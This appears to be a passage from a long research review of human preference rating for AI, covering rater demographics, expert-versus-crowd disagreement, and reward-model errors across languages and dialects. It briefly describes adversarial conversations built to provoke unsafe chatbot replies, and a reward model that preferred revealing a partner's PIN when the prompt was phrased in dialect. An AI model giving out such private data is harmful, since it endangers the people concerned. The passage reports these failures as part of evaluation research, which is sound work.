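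The models' ranking depended on where participants came from. Compared with their overall ranks, one small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. But a small change in scores can move a model several places, because the leading models scored so similarly that the top-ranked model often differed between random samples of 100 people.

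Participants also talked about different topics. Kirk and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the possible links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1 per cent expected by chance. Older people, for example, asked more about travel and elections. The researchers reduced the problem by analysing participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation, but some of the regional difference may still be due to the topics discussed rather than the raters.

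In another experiment, closer to a developer's decision, they let a small sample of participants choose one model for everyone, then measured how everyone else had rated it. When only men chose, the model tended to suit other people less well. In the American data, 100 white participants chose models that the population as a whole rated slightly higher than those chosen by a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45 per cent of the time when participants saw it beside three others.

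More recent data suggest that age matters most. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) analyses HUMAINE, a leaderboard built from people's choices between models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. People aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 9.7 per cent for those under 35.

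According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), HUMAINE holds 174,000 votes on 33 models. For the 15 models the paper examines, the largest ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. Smaller groups have noisier rankings, and noise alone makes an average shift look bigger.

DICES, a dataset led by Google researchers, avoids the problem of differing topics because every rater judged the same material. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 American raters, aiming for equal numbers across age and racial groups, and dropped 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each answered 16 questions about every conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that counted as a rating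 of unsafe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They found that combinations of characteristics affected ratings. South Asian and East Asian women, for instance, rated differently than their race and gender, taken separately, would predict. Indigenous raters seemed especially sensitive to harmful conversations, but there were only ten of them.

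In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racial violence explain the gap. They chose this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably much smaller.

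### Evidence that groups hardly differ

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people what someone in a difficult social situation should do. In one scenario, a manager is as afraid of layoffs as the team is, and wonders whether to admit it. Each of the 2,262 scenarios offered two actions, one of which displayed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Ten people judged each scenario, giving about 23,000 ratings. The table shows how often members of each group chose the action that displayed the trait.

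| Trait | England | United States | Other countries | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% |

Most of the gaps are three percentage points or less. The largest is six points, on empathy, between the youngest raters and those aged 45 to 54. This is good evidence that age and gender have little effect on broad tendencies in social advice, at least among the English and Americans. It is much weaker evidence about culture, because people from all other countries combined gave only about 7 per cent of the ratings.

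The averages could also hide disagreement about particular scenarios. Suppose younger people always recommend speaking up at work and never at home, while older people recommend the reverse. If the scenarios were split evenly between work and home, both groups would score 50 per cent for assertiveness despite disagreeing every time. A split this extreme is unlikely, but milder disagreements could cancel out in the same way.

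Effects also cancel out in this way in ratings of hate speech. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive comments. In one of them, age had no clear effect by itself, but older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, and older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones.

In two of the four datasets, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the analysis accounted for differences between individual raters. Earlier researchers had found demographic effects in one of these two, a set of offensive comments. Accounting for individual differences matters because each of the 262 raters judged about 50 comments. If three unusually strict raters happen to be over 60, they contribute about 150 strict ratings. An analysis that treats every rating as independent will overstate the evidence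 that older people are stricter, because those 150 ratings come from only three people.

Maurer and colleagues used a cautious method that shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest differences between groups. They did find that backgrounds mattered for certain kinds of comment. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. But such patterns were not very stable. When they randomly split the raters of a third dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

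### Group averages and individual ratings

Two groups can have clearly different averages even though knowing someone's group tells you little about how that person will rate. Statisticians describe this with the share of variance explained. Variance is the average squared distance between the ratings and their mean. The share explained by a group is the part of it that disappears when each rating is compared with its own group's mean instead of the overall mean:

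$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distances from group means}}{\text{squared distances from the overall mean}}$$

Suppose five raters from each of two groups score an answer from 1 to 7. Group A gives scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (mean 3), and Group B gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 (mean 4). The squared distances of the scores from the overall mean of 3.5 add up to 22.5, and their squared distances from their own group's mean add up to 20. Group membership therefore explains the difference of 2.5, which is 11 per cent of the variance.

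A full point between the averages is a clear difference, and with a thousand raters in each group, chance would not explain it. But knowing a rater's group barely helps predict that person's score. Guessing 3.5 for everyone would be wrong by 1.3 points on average, and guessing each group's mean would be wrong by 1.2. Of the 25 possible pairs with one rater from each group, the Group B rater would give the higher score in 15 and the Group A rater in six.

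The figure is almost the same for the lynching conversation. Seventy per cent of its Black raters and 36 per cent of its White raters called it unsafe, but race explains about 11 per cent of the variance in those answers. Guessing that all these raters said "unsafe" would be right for 52 per cent of them, and guessing by race would be right for 67 per cent. The conversation was chosen for its large gap, and its subject is closely tied to race.

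Reliable estimates across many items are hard to find. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, state that demographic factors account for 8 per cent of the variance in judgments of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. Their own figures don't support this. They report a variance of 33.72 for differences between tweets, 5.54 for differences between individual raters and 0.30 for language. A statistical model of this type also assumes a fixed amount of chance variation in each yes-or-no judgment, equal to π²/3, or about 3.29. Chance then makes up

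$$\frac{3.29}{33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29} \approx 8\%$$

The 8 per cent is therefore the leftover chance variation, while the tweets account for about 79 per cent and individual raters for about 13 per cent. These shares exclude the effects of demographics. The raters' share covers only the differences that remain after the model has allowed for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, so people with the same demographics still disagreed quite a lot.

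Some of the demographic effects that Mohammadi and colleagues report look large but are easy to misread when taken one at a time. Being Black multiplied the odds of calling a tweet sexist by 5.5, and living in Africa multiplied them by 0.06. The odds for a Black rater in Africa were therefore about a third of those for an otherwise similar White rater in Europe, even though the first number alone would suggest they were higher.

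Low shares of explained variance are also normal in this kind of data. In PRISM, an answer's length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6 per cent of the variance in scores, although people plainly notice when a chatbot refuses to answer. Raters' backgrounds could therefore still affect their ratings even if demographics explained only a small percentage of the variance, because many other things affect each rating too.

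### Does a label help to predict a person?

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared demographic labels with individual identity more directly in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans gave a total of 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text seemed. Then they trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text.

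The researchers trained several versions of the model. One used only the text, and another also used the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third used the text and an identification number for the rater, which has no meaning itself but lets the model learn from that person's other ratings. A fourth used all of this information.

When the test used new texts but the same raters as the training data, the demographic labels improved predictions a little. The raters' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding the labels to the numbers brought no substantial further gain. When the test used raters who were not in the training data, the labels gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Only the second test resembles recruitment, because a developer filling a quota knows a new rater's demographics but not how that person judges.

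Labels helped with familiar raters but not with new ones, and Orlikowski and colleagues suspected this was because the labels identified individual raters. If a dataset contains only one Asian man in his fifties with a college degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would. To check, they separated raters with a unique combination of labels from those who shared theirs with others. The gains came mostly from the raters with unique combinations.

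All the raters were American, so the experiment couldn't test whether nationality would have helped. The model may also have had too few examples to learn a real pattern in the safety ratings, which came from DICES and had only 104 raters spread across many demographic combinations. Earlier work by Fleisig and colleagues had found that demographics predicted ratings better than raters' identification numbers did. Still, the result agrees with the reanalysis of hate-speech ratings, where clear effects of a single characteristic mostly disappeared once the model accounted for individual raters.

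### When a demographic quota helps

Backgrounds can matter a lot to a developer even if they predict individuals' ratings poorly, because developers usually train on many people's combined choices. In DICES, a large majority of the Black raters called the lynching conversation unsafe, while most of the White raters did not. The label for that conversation would therefore depend on whether the panel was made up of Black or White raters, even though race explains only 11 per cent of the variance.

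The size of the quota matters as well. With one Black rater for every four White raters, about 43 per cent of the panel would call the conversation unsafe, which is still a minority. Black raters would have to make up about 42 per cent of the panel to change the result. A quota that matches the population can thus meet a diversity requirement without affecting what the model learns. Maurer and colleagues recommend that developers instead recruit more heavily for items where a group's experience is likely to matter. For example, many women of different backgrounds should rate comments that contain slurs against women, while ordinary items may need no special recruitment. This costs less than balancing every panel, but someone has to recognise in advance which items are sensitive, and that may itself take knowledge of the community.

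Proportional quotas make more sense when a developer wants to know what a whole population likes. The PRISM experiment suggests that leaving out a group tends to make the chosen model worse for that group's members. Quotas also give some protection against an accidental sample, since an open invitation on an online platform attracts whoever happens to use it. Both benefits hold even if group membership predicts individual ratings poorly.

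None of this makes raters experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of adults in a Muslim community could judge the grandfather question properly, compared with one in a thousand people on a rating platform. Recruiting from the community would make each rater 20 times as likely to be qualified, but a quota of 20 such raters would still include no qualified person about two times in three. In the earlier example, the better answer scored higher only if experts made more than two-sevenths of the comparisons (about 29 per cent), which is far above 2 per cent.

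The quota could even make the result worse. In a mostly Hanafi community, ordinary members may choose the incomplete answer more often than outsiders do, because it matches what they learned at home. Their backgrounds would then change the ratings considerably, but in the wrong direction, and a developer might mistake the change for local knowledge.

Age, gender and nationality barely reveal whether someone has studied inheritance law. If the results from *Beyond Demographics* carry over to this kind of question, a rater's past ratings predict their future ones better than demographics do. But past ratings don't show whether the rater is right, because someone can make the same mistake every time. To check that, a developer needs someone qualified to write some questions with answers it can trust.

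## Where do experts and ordinary raters disagree?

Few researchers, if any, have asked cultural experts and general raters to judge the same model answers and compared the results. Most cultural projects hire one group or the other. The best evidence therefore comes from translation, literature, counselling and medicine, where researchers have compared trained and untrained raters. How far it applies to culture depends on what the raters were judging.

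The nearest cultural evidence is in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), for which native Arabic speakers scored answers from 1 (strongly inappropriate for the culture) to 5 (fully appropriate). Each of the 50 answers that divided them most received both a 1 and a 5. The raters' recorded times did not suggest that they were rushing. An answer to "Can a man marry two women at the same time?" received scores of 1, 1 and 5, and the paper attributes the split to "depth of jurisprudential scrutiny". A short "yes" might satisfy a reader who knows that Islamic law allows a man more than one wife, while another might object that it leaves out the conditions or Tunisia's ban on the practice. All the raters were native speakers, and the scores alone don't show which of them knew the law best.

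An expert and a general rater may choose different answers because the expert noticed an error that the general rater missed. They may also notice the same things but have different standards of quality, or want different things from the answer because their values differ. The expert's choice is clearly better only when the disagreement comes from an error. A developer can often identify the cause by showing the general rater the expert's reason. For example, a general rater will probably accept that an answer giving a grandfather the whole estate is incomplete after learning that most Sunni schools let the deceased person's brothers inherit alongside him, but may still like a phrase after learning that it is a cliché.

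### Errors that only experts see

Translation is the clearest example, because raters can settle most questions about accuracy by checking the original text. WMT, an annual contest, ranks machine translation systems partly by human ratings. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examined ten sets of translations from the 2020 contest for each of two language pairs, most produced by machines and the rest by human translators. The texts were 1,418 short passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English.

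Three professional translators, from a pool of six for each language pair, marked the errors in every passage. A major error carried a penalty of five points, a minor error one point, and a minor punctuation error a tenth of a point. A separate pool of six professionals scored each passage overall from 0 to 6, and so did crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Because these professionals and the crowd workers used the same scale, a difference between their scores is unlikely to come from the rating format.

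For Chinese-to-English translation, both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations first and second. The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and the human translations second and seventh. Based on the published averages, the rank correlation between the crowd workers and the professionals who marked errors is 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Between the two groups of professionals, it is above 0.99.

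The crowd workers seem to have missed losses of meaning in particular. The best machine translation had 1.41 more penalty points per passage than the weaker human one, and about three-quarters of that gap came from accuracy errors rather than awkward English. An inaccurate translation can still read well, as the incomplete answer about the grandfather does.

The crowd did much better at rating English-to-German translations, where its rank correlation with the error-marking professionals was 0.90. But it still placed the best human translation less than half a point above the worst machine one, while professionals using the same scale saw a gap of 1.8 points. Some of the disorder in the Chinese results was probably chance, because the crowd's averages for eight of the ten translations lay within 0.12 points of each other, and each passage had only one crowd rating but three professional ones.

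These results should apply fairly well to cultural answers that an outside source can settle, such as what a school of law teaches or what a dialect word means. They also suggest that untrained raters become less useful as models improve. Almost anyone could tell a good translation from a bad one when translations were poor, but the remaining errors are subtle.

Sometimes untrained raters do about as well as experts. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) compared how experts and crowd workers identified comments in online discussions that inappropriately target other people. Experts marked 134 comments on average and crowd workers marked 141. Agreement between the groups was only moderate, and the paper reports notable discrepancies, so the similar totals don't mean that they marked the same comments. The task probably needs less special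 knowledge than translation does, because most adults have seen people attack each other online.

Experts can also miss errors slightly outside their training. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, on nine existing questions about false beliefs linking race and biology. Five physicians and five health equity experts, who study unfair differences in health between groups, checked each answer. One answer repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one physician and one health equity expert reported it. Most of the ten raters also passed answers that recommended an outdated kidney formula with an adjustment for race.

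The experts may have worked too fast, since they spent a median of just over a minute on each item across the whole study. But they may also have lacked the relevant knowledge, like the classical Hanafi scholar who doesn't know Egypt's inheritance statute. A developer who hires "a physician" or "an Islamic scholar" may still not get the specific knowledge a question needs.

### Different standards of quality

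*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Graduates of leading American creative writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one author. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same from a prompt. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Then 28 expert readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) background and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgments.

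Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than they are. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the human excerpt's odds are $(1-p)/p$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The expert readers' odds ratio of 0.16 for style therefore means that they chose the prompted AI excerpt about 29 per cent of the time, a clear but far from unanimous preference for human writing. The table converts all the odds ratios this way and adds the kappas within each group.

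| AI excerpt | Question | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Experts' kappa | General readers' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Trained on the author's books | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Trained on the author's books | Better written | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

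Experts and general readers leaned in opposite directions on the quality of prompted writing. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, but over thousands of choices their slight preference for the AI excerpts was much too consistent to be chance. They seem to have had different tastes from the experts rather than simply being careless.

The experts were apparently reacting to signs of machine writing. The more confidently a detection program classed a prompted model's excerpt as AI writing, the less often experts chose it. General readers were much less sensitive to these signs. The density of clichés and similar features accounted for about 16 per cent of the effect. Training the model on an author's books removed most of the signs. The program then flagged only 3 per cent of the AI excerpts, and both groups preferred the AI excerpts to the human ones.

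A writing teacher might call a cliché an error, but it differs from a mistranslated clause because a reader who enjoys it hasn't misunderstood anything. Fidelity to an author's style is closer to a matter of fact. General readers may have split evenly on it because many had never read the author. If so, the experts' judgments of style deserve more weight than their judgments of quality.

The expert readers had also written the human excerpts, although none judged their own work. They may have favoured prose like theirs, but this can't explain why they later preferred the trained ChatGPT. For cultural questions, a bigger limit is that they trained in American writing programmes and read Han Kang in English. A reader trained in Urdu poetry would probably disagree with casual readers about a ghazal in a similar way, but the experiment gives no evidence that an American MFA would help anyone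 judge one. The models are also from 2024, so newer ones may do better from a prompt alone.

In counselling, the person who receives an answer can also judge it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 written conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers answered the same 21 questions, from four questionnaires, about each conversation. The experts agreed with one another (median kappa 0.58) more than the crowd agreed with them (0.33).

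The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter remarked that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everybody goes through. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the others thought the remark validated the person's feelings, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. In 48 per cent of the conversations the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding.

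Yet the people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowd than with the experts on most of the questions they rated. They had given their own ratings for nine questions, such as how far a reply would make someone feel understood, and the crowd came closer to those ratings on six, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowd workers and support seekers may both be rating generously out of politeness, which would bring their scores together even if the crowd had no real insight. Even so, a support seeker's own rating is strong evidence of how a reply made that person feel.

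A developer who wants replies that users welcome might therefore trust the crowd, while one who wants replies that follow good counselling practice should trust the experts. Neither group's ratings measure which replies help people most in the long run. The same choice arises with the greeting in a Japanese office, where the manager's reaction matters more than a scholar's idea of correct form.

Professionals seem to share their standards. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to judge answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist on the forum and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance,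 but also works with several raters and graded scores. Alpha ranged from 0.72 for harmful language to 0.83 for empathy. The researchers calculated it separately for each question and averaged the results, so it mainly reflects how consistently the professionals distinguished between the four answers to a question.

The therapists' answers scored 2.60 out of 5 overall, while the three models' answers scored between 3.26 and 4.29. This doesn't establish that the professionals disagreed with the public, even though forum users had voted the therapists' answers highest. The study had no group of general raters, and the voters never saw the models' answers, so they may have picked the best of a poor set.

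The professionals' comments suggest where the public might disagree with them. On average, in 17 per cent of their verdicts on the therapists' answers and 14 per cent of those on Llama's, they objected to advice that a professional should give only after assessing the person, such as recommending a particular therapy technique. A general reader might find that advice the most useful part of the answer. Islamic scholars who object to machine-made fatwas could mark down a direct ruling for much the same reason, even though the believer who asked would prefer a ruling to a referral.

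### Different values

EquityMedQA also collected ratings from 262 American consumers with no medical or health equity training. These consumers and two kinds of expert judged the same 238 Med-PaLM 2 answers for bias. Somewhat more than half of the questions were ordinary medical ones, and the rest were provocative, often with a prejudiced assumption built in.

| | Physicians | Health equity experts | Consumers |
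|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 11 | 9 | 262 |
| Ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Answers that a majority called biased | 4 of 238 | 19 of 238 | 50 of 238 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Here the untrained raters were the harshest, the reverse of what happened in counselling. Because untrained raters are not always too lenient, a developer can't correct for their lack of expertise by subtracting a fixed amount from their scores.

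The consumers hardly agreed on which answers were biased (their alpha was 0.02), so their ratings don't show that the experts had missed bias. Whether a consumer reported bias depended much more on the person than on the answer. Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported it in 68 per cent of their ratings, compared with 22 per cent for those over 65. The experts' alphas are low too. Two physicians usually gave the same verdict, but mostly because they rarely reported any bias.

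Differences in attention may explain some of the gap. Each consumer judged three answers in a median of 13 minutes, or roughly four minutes per answer, while the experts worked through hundreds of items at about a minute each. Pfohl and colleagues also suggest that consumers may report bias as a precaution when a question is beyond their knowledge.

Values probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. The rating form listed six kinds of bias. Some are largely factual, such as information that is wrong for certain groups, but others depend on what the rater thinks an answer should do. One example on the form is an answer about cancer deaths that correctly states that one group tends to be diagnosed later, but doesn't mention that its members have worse access to diagnosis and treatment. Two people could accept every fact in that answer and still disagree about whether the omission is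 bias.

Physicians and health equity experts differed almost threefold on these answers, although both groups are experts. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look first for biological explanations of illness and health equity experts for social ones. When the two groups compared two models' answers to ordinary health questions for bias, physicians saw no difference 96 per cent of the time and health equity experts 79 per cent. On EquityMedQA's deliberately difficult questions, however, the two groups reported bias at similar rates (14 and 13 per cent).

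Cultural questions are likely to produce at least as much of this kind of disagreement. A jurist, an anthropologist and an ordinary believer might find very different amounts of disrespect in the same answers about their religion. The jurist can correct the believer about what religious law requires, but has no special authority on whether a description of believers is insulting. A developer should treat ratings of disrespect as evidence about a community's views.

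### When experts disagree with one another

Deferring to experts is of little use if they can't agree on what counts as an error, and they don't always agree even with themselves. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts, all language technology researchers or computer industry workers, scored business proposals that computer systems had generated from patents. They scored them on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness, and rescored some of them about three months later. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, and the others moved up or down by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight repeated scores, so it is a rough guide at best.

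Lin and colleagues also tested whether experts can put their standards into words. They adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. The model predicted the exact score 20 to 39 per cent of the time when given only a description of the expert's background. When they added the criteria that the expert claimed to use, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores did not help either.

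One explanation is that the experts relied partly on judgment they couldn't express as rules. Another is that they wrote their criteria after the original scoring and may have described what they thought they should have done. The method could also be the problem, because researchers have mostly used it to correct single facts in a model, not to teach it a person's taste. The model did best on qualities that someone can judge from the proposal itself, averaging 36 per cent accuracy for technical validity. It did worst on those that require outside knowledge or values, with only 4 per cent for innovativeness.

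Nobody knows the right score for a business proposal, so these experts are more like judges of a poem than jurists dividing an estate. A jurist can state the Maliki rule on grandfathers in a sentence and would presumably give the same verdict three months later. A critic would probably leave out more than the jurist when trying to write down what makes a ghazal good. This matters for rubrics because they depend on someone being able to write the criteria down.

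Medicine lies in between. HealthBench is a medical test from OpenAI in which a language model marks answers against written criteria. To check the marking, OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case had two physicians, and they agreed on 77.5 per cent of cases. Because 77 per cent of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. The original HealthBench paper reported lower agreement between physicians, at 55 to 75 per cent, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

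Most of the variance in verdicts, 81.8 per cent, depended on how a particular physician judged a particular case, or on chance. Differences between criteria explained 15.8 per cent, and differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were explained only 2.4 per cent. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate real differences of opinion from momentary ones. In an older study that the two researchers cite, pathologists who read the same borderline breast biopsies again agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 per cent of the time.

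A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Where the question was ambiguous or lacked necessary context, physicians disagreed on 28 per cent of cases, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. Where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4 per cent, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. The labels explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

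The question about the grandfather and two brothers has this fault, since it doesn't mention the family's country or school of law. A Hanafi and a Maliki scholar might each assume their own school and then disagree about an answer. If the user had specified Maliki law, both could say whether the answer was correct. If scholars behave like the physicians, those from different schools may well agree that an answer to the vague version should report the dispute, even though they would decide the case differently.

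### Vague requests and matters of style

General raters face the same problem with vague requests. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies why people chose different answers in two collections of preference data. The researchers developed the categories from 100 disagreements in each collection, and three of them then tested the categories on 50 more from each. Some requests didn't make clear what the user wanted, so raters guessed differently. For others, raters chose according to personal taste.

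Many of the remaining disagreements were about how long the answer should be, how it should be organised and what sort of reader it should suit. Earlier researchers had found that raters favour longer answers on average, but individual raters often wanted different lengths. Raters also disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, and about which of two refusals was better.

None of these disagreements requires special knowledge, so they can easily hide the ones that do. If an expert on inheritance law and a general rater choose different answers, the developer can't tell whether they disagree about the law or the use of bullet points.

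Developers can remove some of this confusion before rating begins by stating the missing context in the prompt and rewriting both answers to a similar length, tone and layout. In the earlier invented example, nine general raters chose the fluent but incomplete answer 70 per cent of the time, and one expert always chose the better one. If fluency was the general raters' only reason, they would choose at random between equally fluent answers. The incomplete answer would then win only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent, of all comparisons, and the one expert would be enough to put the better answer ahead.

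Real raters would behave less predictably. Someone who knows the law would also have to check that the rewriting hadn't changed the legal content. A model trained only on comparisons between equally well-written answers might learn little about writing clearly, so developers would still need ordinary comparisons to teach style.

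## Do reward models trained on general raters miss culturally wrong answers?

Developers rarely rewrite both answers to the same standard before collecting ratings, so the better-written answer is sometimes the wrong one, and most raters may be unable to tell. A reward model trained on their choices could then give the wrong answer the higher score. Researchers have found that reward models make many cultural mistakes, but they have rarely checked whether the raters are the cause.

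### How general raters can outvote experts

Take the question about the grandfather and two brothers again, with new invented numbers. A share $e$ of the raters can see that the fluent answer, which gives the grandfather everything, leaves out the view of most Sunni schools. These raters pick the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, since even experts are sometimes careless. The others pick it 40 per cent of the time, because the wrong one reads better. The correct answer then wins with probability

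$$P = 0.95e + 0.40(1-e) = 0.40 + 0.55e$$

The Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a difference between the two answers' scores, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. When the difference is negative, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

| Raters who see the error | Correct answer wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 5% | 42.75% | −0.29 |
| 10% | 45.5% | −0.18 |
| 18.2% | 50% | 0 |
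| 30% | 56.5% | +0.26 |
| 50% | 67.5% | +0.73 |

Raters pick the correct answer more than half the time only if more than about 18 per cent of them are experts who see the error. If general raters pick the correct answer with probability $g$ and experts with probability $x$, the experts' share has to exceed $(0.5-g)/(x-g)$. This threshold depends heavily on $g$. It would rise to 31 per cent if general raters picked the correct answer 30 per cent of the time instead of 40, and fall to zero if they chose at random.

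Collecting more labels from the same pool makes the majority more likely to pick the wrong answer. Suppose 5 per cent of the pool can see the error. If 11 raters compare the two answers, a majority will pick the correct one 31 per cent of the time, by luck. With 101 raters this falls to 7 per cent, and with 1,001 raters to about two in a million.

A gap of 0.29 is small, but training can magnify its effect. In the standard theory of RLHF, full training multiplies the odds of a language model giving one answer over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the wrong answer grow about 19-fold. A model that initially gave each answer equally often would then give the wrong one 95 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this limit.

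The arithmetic covers only this pair of answers, but a real reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, most of which only one person has rated. Easy questions may teach it that raters like accurate answers. If it also picked up some inheritance law from its original training on text, it might score the correct answer higher even though most raters of that pair would not. It could just as well learn that raters like fluent answers, and only testing can show which happens.

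### When only the language changes

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models pick the better answer as accurately in other languages as in English. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 English prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and translated it into 23 languages with Google Translate. People checked the translations and removed prompts with several errors or with concepts specific to English. The better answer to each prompt stayed the same, so a drop in accuracy would come from the language or the translation.

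Reward models trained directly on preference data lost more than 8 per cent in accuracy on average, and the worst lost more than 13 per cent. General language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3 per cent. The losses were largest in ordinary chat, where one reward model's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points.

Removing concepts specific to English left little cultural content in the test. But one part bears more directly on expertise, because its correct labels come from human translators who scored several translations of the same text. Eurus, a reward model trained on preference data, agreed with the translators 91 per cent of the time when choosing between the best and worst translations, but 69 per cent of the time when the translators' scores were close. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The translators themselves might have disagreed about some of the close pairs, though the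 pattern fits the earlier evidence that untrained raters can recognise a bad translation but miss subtle errors.

Even within English, a change of dialect can make reward models less accurate. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used grammar and spelling rules to convert 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the converted items, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

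Some of the mistakes were serious. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked for "my partner's iPhone PIN", but preferred an answer that gave a number when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher, even when the user had written in African American Language.

The rules may have exaggerated this bias. In an earlier check, speakers of the dialect had rated some of the converted text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might reasonably give lower scores to writing that sounds odd. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 texts, mostly tweets, that people had written in the dialect, along with mainstream English versions written by other people. Six models scored the mainstream English higher, nine scored the African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. These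 texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so they are an imperfect check too.

It is also unclear whether speakers of African American Language want chatbots to use it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours standard English replies may therefore match some speakers' wishes. But few would want it to prefer a less safe answer because they wrote the question in the dialect, and any fluent speaker could have caught that mistake without special training.

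### Tests of cultural content

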